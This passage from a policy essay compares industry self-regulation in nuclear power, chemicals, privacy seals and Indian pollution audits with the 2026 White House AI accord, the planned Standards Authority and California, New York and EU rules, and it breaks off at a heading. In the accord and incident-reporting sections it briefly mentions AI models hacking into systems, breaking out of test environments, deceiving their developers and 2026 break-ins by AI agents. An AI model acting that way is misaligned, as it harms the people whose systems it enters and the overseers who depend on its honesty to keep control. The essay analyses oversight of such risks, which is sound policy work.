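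AI companies' fortunes are only partly tied together. They compete for the same customers and guard their methods, whereas most US utilities in 1979 were local monopolies and could help one another run reactors without losing customers. Antitrust law may also limit what AI companies can agree on, and a waiver would carry its own risks. Huamani and Chan report that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such a waiver, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in response that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind it.

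In these respects AI is more like offshore drilling than nuclear power. The National Commission warned that INPO's model would need changes for the oil industry, where companies were more varied, worked in new environments with changing technology, and feared exposing trade secrets. But it also noted that nuclear utilities had been far less united before Three Mile Island. A serious AI accident might create some of the cohesion the AI industry now lacks.

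The lack of agreed measures is a more basic obstacle, because without them an industry body could claim success whatever happened. Crashes are easy to count, but people disagree about whether a chatbot's bad medical advice, a biased hiring decision and a break-in by an AI agent belong in the same total, or how to weigh them. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that AI companies need scientifically valid ways to test and measure their models, and that regulation would have less power without them.

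The Peach Bottom case suggests that what matters most is having a regulator that can step in when self-regulation fails. No US agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors, so an AI company that ignored its peers would risk much less than Philadelphia Electric did. The planned AI body modelled on FINRA would need compulsory membership or some other legal backing to have comparable force. The 737 MAX case also shows that legal powers are of little use to a regulator that does not know what it is approving.

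### Why a few successes cannot establish cause

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power, two industries in which they consider industry groups key to improving safety. Such cases can show how self-regulation succeeds but not how often, because the selection leaves out failures.

The National Commission describes two failures of voluntary regulation. In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks. Four years later the SEC's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities opposed regulation of toxic coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan for managing it instead. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash-laden waste.

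Timing can also make a programme look better than it is. Industries tend to launch reforms after unusually bad years, and ordinary years usually follow. Suppose an industry averages six fatal accidents a year, occurring independently and at random. About 15% of years will have nine or more. If the industry starts a safety programme after a year with nine, accidents will on average fall by a third the next year even if the programme does nothing. CAST's ten-year record is less vulnerable to this than a comparison of two years, but a bad year in the baseline would still exaggerate the improvement.

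The three histories also cannot show which of the four conditions matter. Nuclear power and aviation met all four, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of a strong regulator from that of shared fate or good measurement. Finance differs from both in too many other ways for a comparison with it to separate these effects.

A stronger test would compare members with similar non-members. This is impossible for US nuclear operators, who all belong to INPO, and nearly impossible for brokers, who must by law join FINRA.

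## Statistical studies of industry codes and audits

Many US chemical firms stayed outside their industry's code, so researchers can compare members with non-members, which they cannot do for nuclear power or stockbroking. Researchers have made similar comparisons for an environmental standard and a website privacy seal. In India, they randomly assigned changes to the audit.

### Responsible Care without outside checks

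In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%, and only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from the rest. In 1989 the industry's US trade association launched a code called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. This fits Nash's observation that environmental codes have emerged in industries that citizens and governments already consider dangerous or untrustworthy.

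The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the result. The association could expel members who persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

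King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that US factories have had to report since 1987, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms up to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, then estimated the normal emissions for a facility of a given size and branch of the industry. Members emitted more than expected when the programme began, and they improved more slowly than non-members afterwards. After 1990, the average non-member's yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and the average member's by about 2.

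These results do not prove that membership slowed firms' improvement. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies only on firms that joined or left, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it, which then had to clean up. But none of their comparisons showed that members improved faster.

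The study also shows why a comparison group matters. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members could have credited the code with real progress. Lenox attributed the decline to other causes, mainly public pressure and more efficient production, in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Who chooses to join

Firms' reasons for joining can distort such comparisons in either direction. The programme will look less effective than it is if firms join because they are struggling to cut pollution and want help, and more effective than it is if they join to get recognition for cuts they already planned. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this distortion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001.

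Their method uses reasons for joining that are unrelated to the plant being studied. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft, gives the example of Dow Chemical, which might join Responsible Care because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then belong to the programme too, although nothing in Louisiana had changed. Any later difference between that plant and similar plants outside the programme is therefore more likely to result from membership.

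The draft covered 2,735 plants. In a simple comparison, members' plants emitted about 20% more toxic air pollution per employee than non-members' plants. The correction reduced the gap to between 3% and 5%, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The programme's effect likely lay between a 2% cut in pollution and a 12% increase. In *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list the published version among studies that found voluntary programmes counter-productive.

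The main weakness is the assumption that what a firm learns at one plant does not make it much cheaper to cut pollution at another. Statistical tests did not contradict this, but the programme was supposed to spread good practice, so some lessons probably spread between plants. The researchers also had no output data, so they used the number of employees instead.

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same two economists applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and reached a more favourable conclusion, that the programme improved members' safety (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the owner's plant and injures its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. A code without outside checks may therefore work best against harms that companies already want to avoid.

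### Adding outside certification

Responsible Care later added the checks it had lacked. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme. The association announced the new checks in 2002, and from 2005 accredited outside auditors examined members' headquarters and plants. Every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

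Vidovic and colleagues used data from 1995 to 2010 to compare how emissions changed after 2005 at members' plants and at other chemical plants. In their preliminary results, certification had no statistically significant effect. Emissions fell in both groups, and members' plants remained dirtier throughout.

Useless audits are only one possible explanation. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its environmental effects, but the certificate did not require any particular level of emissions. Government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for a voluntary programme to add. Members also had three years' notice of the audits, so the study would have missed any improvements they made before 2005 to prepare.

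### ISO 14001

The certification added to Responsible Care was modelled on ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems. ISO 14001 is the closest precedent for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, because certification to either standard covers an organisation's routines rather than its results.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, examined more than 3,000 US facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major pollution sources. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers accounted for each facility's past emissions and legal record, and for the chance that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification. In a companion article on nearly 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash found that certified facilities also complied with the law better than they would have without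 the standard.

The title refers to the standard's weak monitoring and penalties. ISO 14001 requires outside audits but does not require firms to publish the findings. Vidovic and colleagues take the results to mean that audits may improve conduct even when the public never sees the findings.

Other studies of ISO 14001 have had mixed results. In their review, Vidovic and colleagues rate Potoski and Prakash's article and a 2006 study by Toffel as the two most systematic, and both had results that favoured the standard. But King and colleagues found in 2005 that certification was not associated with lower emissions, and several early favourable studies relied on managers' own answers to questionnaires.

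ISO 14001 audits seem to have helped, while similar audits of Responsible Care members did not. One difference is that facilities chose ISO 14001, whereas the chemical association required all its members to be certified. A manager who volunteers for an audit may already intend to improve, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this. The effect of certification may therefore be smaller than Potoski and Prakash estimated. If so, a government that made ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory should expect less improvement than studies of early volunteers suggest.

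### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

TRUSTe, founded in the 1990s, sold websites a privacy seal to display to visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether websites with the seal deserved more trust than others. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs a site offered and scanned for spyware.

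In Edelman's study of about half a million popular websites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one. The gap remained when he accounted for each site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

About 17 of every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 of every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. Since untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to display it, by Bayes' rule the seal should have made a well-informed visitor slightly more suspicious.

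Adverse selection explains how this could happen. The seal added little for famous sites, which visitors already trusted, but a dubious site could use it to reassure people who would otherwise have stayed away. Dubious sites therefore had the most to gain from applying, and TRUSTe did little to stop them. It relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, and many of its rules repeated what the law or credit card companies already required. In ten years it revoked two certificates. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and did not require any member to change anything as a result. Edelman (2006) also points to how TRUSTe was paid, since a certifier of this kind earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for rejecting an applicant.

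The early members were reputable, and their reputation may have attracted the others. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests. The untrustworthy share of members rose to 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. (These figures include less popular members, which the 5.4% figure excludes.) Edelman suggests that visitors were slow to notice the decline. Hundreds of firms kept renewing their seals, and they could measure whether the seal was profitable because a website can show it to some visitors and not others. The seal probably raised trust, but much of that trust was unwarranted.

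BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor, had more trustworthy members. Only 3 of the 287 sites with its privacy seal were untrustworthy, although the sample is too small to show that they were better than average. It examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. It also built up a backlog, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed the scheme to new applicants.

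TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. Both claims could be true without refuting him, because a bad site can improve and still be worse than average. But they expose a limit of the study, which compared sites at a single point in time and so cannot show whether certification improved any of them. SiteAdvisor also tested for junk mail and spyware, while TRUSTe mainly certified privacy policies. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

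### Changing who pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on auditor independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit that should have cost about 40,000 to carry out at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

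Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. They chose about half at random to enter it for two years, and the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
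- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew that these back-checks might happen but not where.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

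Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors seem to have invented readings low enough to pass and high enough to look realistic. The table shows the share of particle readings that fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

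| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

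About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Honest reports changed behaviour where they were likely to lead to a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

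The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few plants with extreme readings under the old system account for part of the fall, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

The experiment also cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay without back-checks would reward auditors who still invented their readings, and back-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to please the plants that hire them.

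### What the better schemes had in common

| Scheme | Outside checks | Sanctions | Who pays the auditor | Who sees the findings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, early years | None required | Expulsion, never used | No auditor | The association | No cut in pollution, but better safety |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Management audits | Loss of membership | The member | The auditor and member | No clear effect on emissions |
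| ISO 14001 | Management audits | Weak | The certified firm | The auditor and firm | Mixed, with some good evidence of lower emissions |
| TRUSTe | Little beyond self-assessment | Two certificates revoked in ten years | The website | TRUSTe | Certified sites less trustworthy |
| Gujarat, old system | Pollution audits | Severe, but based on false reports | The plant | The regulator | 29% of readings falsely within the limit |
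| Gujarat, new system | Pollution audits and back-checks | Severe, with auditors' pay tied to accuracy | A central fund | The regulator | Far fewer false reports and less pollution |

Outside checks alone are not enough. Gujarat's plants had nominally independent auditors for more than a decade, and the regulator considered their reports useless. The auditors began reporting honestly when they no longer depended on the plants for work and someone checked what they reported. Schemes also do better when the auditor measures the harm itself, although the ISO 14001 studies suggest that auditing a company's routines sometimes helps.

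Sanctions matter because they give companies a reason to care about the findings. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator was already using its powers, and about one in ten plants lost their utilities at least once. A scheme that improved its audits but punished nobody might get accurate reports without changing how companies behave. King concludes from his research that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members.

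The evidence on publishing audit results is weaker. Gujarat's audits reduced pollution even though the results went to the regulator rather than the public, so publication is not essential where a regulator acts on the results. Where no regulator does, publication may partly substitute for regulatory action. Research by Sharkey and Bromley on thousands of public companies, summarised in The Society Pages, found that companies were more likely to reduce toxic emissions when more of their competitors had received ratings for social responsibility. The effect depended on competition and regulation in the industry.

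### From thousands of plants to a handful of AI companies

These studies needed hundreds or thousands of plants or websites, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. If they all sign the same code at about the same time, researchers will have no non-signers to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem has made codes in other concentrated industries hard to evaluate. A code for frontier developers could work well or fail without leaving clear statistical evidence.

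Measurement is a harder problem. King and Lenox studied emissions partly because major accidents were too rare to reveal much about any one company, and they doubted that a similar study would be possible in most industries. AI has no equivalent of the toxic emissions reports they used. Back-checks in Gujarat worked because two competent teams sampling the same chimney should get similar readings. But two teams testing an AI model for dangerous abilities may honestly disagree, because the result depends on how skilfully each questions the model. Paying auditors by how closely their results match could encourage them to copy one another's methods.

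Back-checks would work better for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported, ran them on the model it later released, or left incidents out of its records. Regulators could also look for the pattern that exposed Gujarat's auditors. If an AI standard required extra safeguards above a certain test score, an unusual number of reported scores just below that score would be a reason to investigate.

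The lesson about auditors' pay is the easiest to apply to AI. A central fund for AI auditors would need only a few contributors, all of which could easily afford to pay, and it would remove the same conflict of interest whatever the auditors measured. Random assignment is less practical, because few auditors may have the skills and each needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. They also note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but that in recent US history this has not been enough without oversight.

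Researchers could partly overcome the small number of companies by comparing individual audits instead. A developer that releases several models a year needs several audits, and researchers could randomly choose which ones a second team repeats in secret. Even five companies would soon provide dozens of cases. Such a trial would show whether back-checks make AI auditors more candid, but not whether a code makes AI safe or whether back-checks lead the public to trust AI more. Neither the pollution studies nor the Gujarat experiment measured whether people who lived near the plants noticed any change.

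## What AI companies have agreed to do in common

The schemes that improved companies' conduct in other industries generally combined outside checks with penalties. Since 2023, AI companies have made common promises with few checks and almost no penalties. The European Union, California and New York have begun to impose some checks and penalties by law.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight promises to the Biden White House. Among other things, they agreed to have insiders and outsiders test models before release, to protect their models from theft, and to report publicly what their systems could and could not do. The promises covered only models more powerful than the best then available. Wheeler (2023) noted in *Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* that the Federal Trade Commission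 (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was responsible for enforcing them. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a voluntary promise can have legal consequences once a company makes it publicly.

Five days after the White House announcement, four of the companies founded the Frontier Model Forum. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework defining what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company chose its own level, so companies could keep the promise while accepting very different amounts of risk.

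### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Despite its name, the accord concerns today's AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

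Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (how far it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or otherwise entering technical systems in unintended ways.
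- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies committed to them regardless.

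Banks have long organised risk control in much the same way, with separate staff to run the controls, check them and report to the board. An AI company's outside auditor therefore examines controls that the company designs itself. Similar audits of management systems had mixed results in other industries. An AI audit could achieve more if the auditor attacked the controls, for instance by trying to get a model to break out of its test environment, but the accord does not require this.

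The accord goes further on outside checks than the Seoul commitments, in which companies only agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders were involved in assessing risks. But it lacks Seoul's promise to stop. Under the four commitments, a company has to fix the problems its auditor finds, but it may keep selling the model while it does so. It also doesn't have to publish the auditor's findings, so customers who want to trust only the companies that pass would have to rely on what companies choose to tell them.

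Amazon and Microsoft made the 2023 promises but did not sign the accord. Neither did any Chinese or European developer, although some had joined the Seoul commitments. Fauchart and Cowan argue that in other industries, the reputation of the whole industry depends on its worst member. If the same is true of AI, the six signatories could all behave well and still have their reputations damaged by an accident at a company that did not sign.

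*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no enforcement mechanism, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. When he listed the agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

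### The first deadlines

The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December 2026, after the six companies met with the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has now promised.

| What each company promises | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
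| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Make public a dated plan for its technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | January 2027 |

In January, outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the promises are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline in the table before any auditing has been done.

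Companies are also to hire their auditors in December, a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. The auditors might well help to write those standards, and would then be judging their own advice. Because the standards are internal, they may differ among the six companies, in which case a customer could not compare a pass at Google with a pass at Meta.

Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the system that produced so many false reports. The board committee is supposed to guard against this, but its independence will vary. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds most of the votes at Meta, so he can decide who sits on its board. Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive may find it hard to insist on delaying a product.

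### A review the public cannot see

The US government also reviews some models itself, under a separate voluntary arrangement. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that created a pre-release review for "covered frontier models", according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. On his first day back in office in January 2025, he had revoked President Biden's AI order, which placed compulsory requirements on developers.

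The White House has kept the details of the new review secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House planned to share them only with a select group of companies that might take part. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a test for dangerous hacking skills could help a developer train its model to pass, or give criminals ideas. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who conducts the review, how long it takes and how many models fail.

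Nguyen, in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, complains that the secrecy makes it hard for AI companies, Congress, US allies and the public to judge how rigorous and fair the review is. Customers cannot tell how much confidence passing the review justifies, because the pass rate is unknown.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a permanent body to write the standards that the accord leaves out. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set one up without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. The planned body then had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but no chief executive.

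The planned Standards Authority is modeled on FINRA, which regulates US brokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors.

Common tests would let customers compare models, as patients compared devices in the heartbeat experiment. Shared incident reports could alert other companies to a danger, unlike United Airlines' internal warning before the 1974 crash. But aviation's confidential reports go to NASA, which does not compete with the airlines. AI companies might hesitate to describe their failures to a body run by their competitors, or might agree to keep embarrassing incidents private.

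An authority that certifies auditors would do the most to repair the accord, because it could establish who is qualified and which business ties disqualify a firm. But it would not by itself remove the conflict of interest. If AI companies fund the authority and also pay the auditors it approves, both the authority and the auditors depend on the companies being audited. The authority's founders would have to give up control over whom it disqualifies before it could serve as the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose.

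The companies have not said what powers the authority would have to punish members, or whether Meta, xAI and developers of open-weight models would join. The role of CAISI, the government centre that tests frontier models, is also undecided. CAISI could supply the authority with test methods, or run its own tests and expose any of the authority's tests that were too easy.

The biggest difference from FINRA is that the authority would have no regulator above it and no law obliging companies to join. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight, according to Stan, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without federal oversight, a member that disliked a ruling could leave. Leaving might still be costly if insurers, banks or government buyers insisted on membership, much as the nuclear utilities' insurer does with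 INPO.

### What the law adds

Three sets of legal rules already address some of the same issues. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers revised to resemble California's, takes effect in January 2027.

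| | Who is covered | What companies must publish | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | A roadmap for safety controls | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee | None |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Undecided beyond three founders | Undecided | Auditors that it certifies | Undecided |
| EU code, safety chapter | Signatories with the most capable models | Summaries of their safety framework and model reports, where needed to manage risk | The EU's AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
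| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | State officials, with no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A safety framework | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

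The laws differ from the accord most in what they make public. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and bars it from making false or misleading statements about those risks. The state can also fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework. The law makes voluntary promises enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise. Its weakness is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

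The accord provides for outside audits, whereas California's SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess risks. The EU code normally requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. A company that followed both the accord and SB 53 would have an auditor and a public framework for the auditor to use, which is better than having either alone.

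How a law defines an incident matters as much as its penalties. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents hurt nobody, so they could fall outside California's definition. The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model and gives companies five days to report them. New York's deadline is 72 hours.

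California's fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of that revenue, whereas the EU's limit of 3% would be $300 million. If skipping a month of safety tests earned that developer $50 million, the California fine would not deter it even if the state were certain to find out. A court could impose several fines, and the publicity might cost more than the fine, but the EU's threat is much stronger.

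The EU can enforce the AI Act against companies whether or not they sign the code. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still comply with the Act in some other way if they offer their models in Europe. Signing mainly gives a company a clearer route to compliance. The White House accord has no such legal duty behind it, so a company could withdraw without having to meet the same obligations another way.

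Governments have also called for common rules between countries. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU asked on 22 September 2026 for international oversight of frontier AI. Two months later, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

### The case for enforceable law

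Critics of the voluntary approach mostly doubt that companies will keep costly promises when nobody can punish them for breaking them. Tech Policy Press' *How to avoid repeating the self-regulatory fallacy with AI* argues that earlier White House efforts without penalties or a watchdog were "nothing more than a handshake agreement", and that companies have ignored their own rules for decades. Academics and civil society groups also had little part in shaping those efforts. The early record of the chemical industry's Responsible Care code supports the concern about unenforced promises.

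Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as saying that the public suffers the harm from developers' unsafe decisions. Pascal argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce that harm. Unlike a promise, a fine or a lawsuit can remove the savings from skipping safety work.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has become less hopeful about voluntary measures. In 2023 he was optimistic partly because of the White House commitments, with the FTC backing them and Congress working on legislation. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he now calls for ways to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. Congress has still not passed a general law on AI safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had already made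 the principles in an earlier report by a House task force obsolete, and that consensus was hard to reach.

Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, go further, claiming that only swift legislation can restore Americans' trust in AI. They want international rules that give a voice to civil society, creators and the people AI affects. Enforceable rules may well change what companies do, but the surveys give little reason to think a statute alone would restore trust, because most people don't know of any AI law in their own country.

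Some of the pressure for legislation comes from the companies themselves. In its June 2026 proposal for federal rules, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argues that democratic processes should settle the main choices about frontier AI, and points out that only the government has classified intelligence and secure facilities for studying certain dangers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for "reverse federalism", under which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI has an interest in this, since one national law is easier to follow than a different law in each state, but its proposal would still turn duties that are now voluntary in most of the country into legal requirements.

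### The case for voluntary rules

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open. Supporters of self-regulation can point out that the six companies set dates for audits about two months after signing the accord, while Congress agreed on nothing in that time. The companies can also revise a standard at their next meeting, whereas a law that names a particular test may keep requiring it after it has stopped being useful.

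Another argument for self-regulation is political. City Journal argues that no one has found a way to calm the anxieties that powerful new technologies create, and that voters in both parties do not know which side has the better plan for AI. CEPA's *A high-voltage vision to regulate AI* suggests that both parties and the industry might accept a self-regulatory model. It gives the example of a Republican-sponsored, industry-backed bill to create a non-government regulator for cybersecurity at water utilities.

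That example supports a different kind of self-regulation from the accord. Under the water bill, Congress would create the regulator, experts from the industry would write the standards, and the government would oversee the result. Nguyen wants Congress to authorise a similar body for AI, which could also certify evaluators and respond to incidents, possibly under the Commerce Department. So people who favour "self-regulation" and people who favour "enforceable standards" sometimes want nearly the same institution. The sharper disagreement is over whether a government should back it, as one does with FINRA and INPO.

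The accord Trump signed relies on outside auditors, but he objects to regulation on the grounds that outsiders can hardly understand such complex models. He has a point about government staffing, since the FAA delegated work to Boeing for a similar reason. But the auditors would face the same complexity. Their audits will be worthless unless outsiders can understand the models, and a regulator could hire or appoint any outsiders who can.

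Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said after the signing that there was no conflict between innovation, technology and safety. If that were always true, companies would do enough safety work without an accord, because it would be profitable. Some of it is, since customers abandon a product that keeps failing. But several AI companies' leaders had agreed that month on the need to slow down, which implies that at least some safety work delays development.

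Zuckerberg defended the accord more modestly, as a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Voluntary schemes have grown stronger over time. Responsible Care added outside audits more than a decade after it began, and brokers did not have to join FINRA's predecessor until 1983. But both changes took far longer than a generation of AI models lasts. King's research also suggests that industries police themselves best under the threat of regulation. That threat now comes mainly from Europe, the states and the courts, because the president opposes new federal rules.

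Lawsuits could supply some of the missing penalties. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over a 2026 hacking incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Courts often ask whether a company took the precautions normal in its industry, and the accord could help define them. An AI company that promised an outside audit and never arranged one would have trouble arguing that it had been careful. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, takes years, and requires a victim who can show who caused it.

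### What counts as independent

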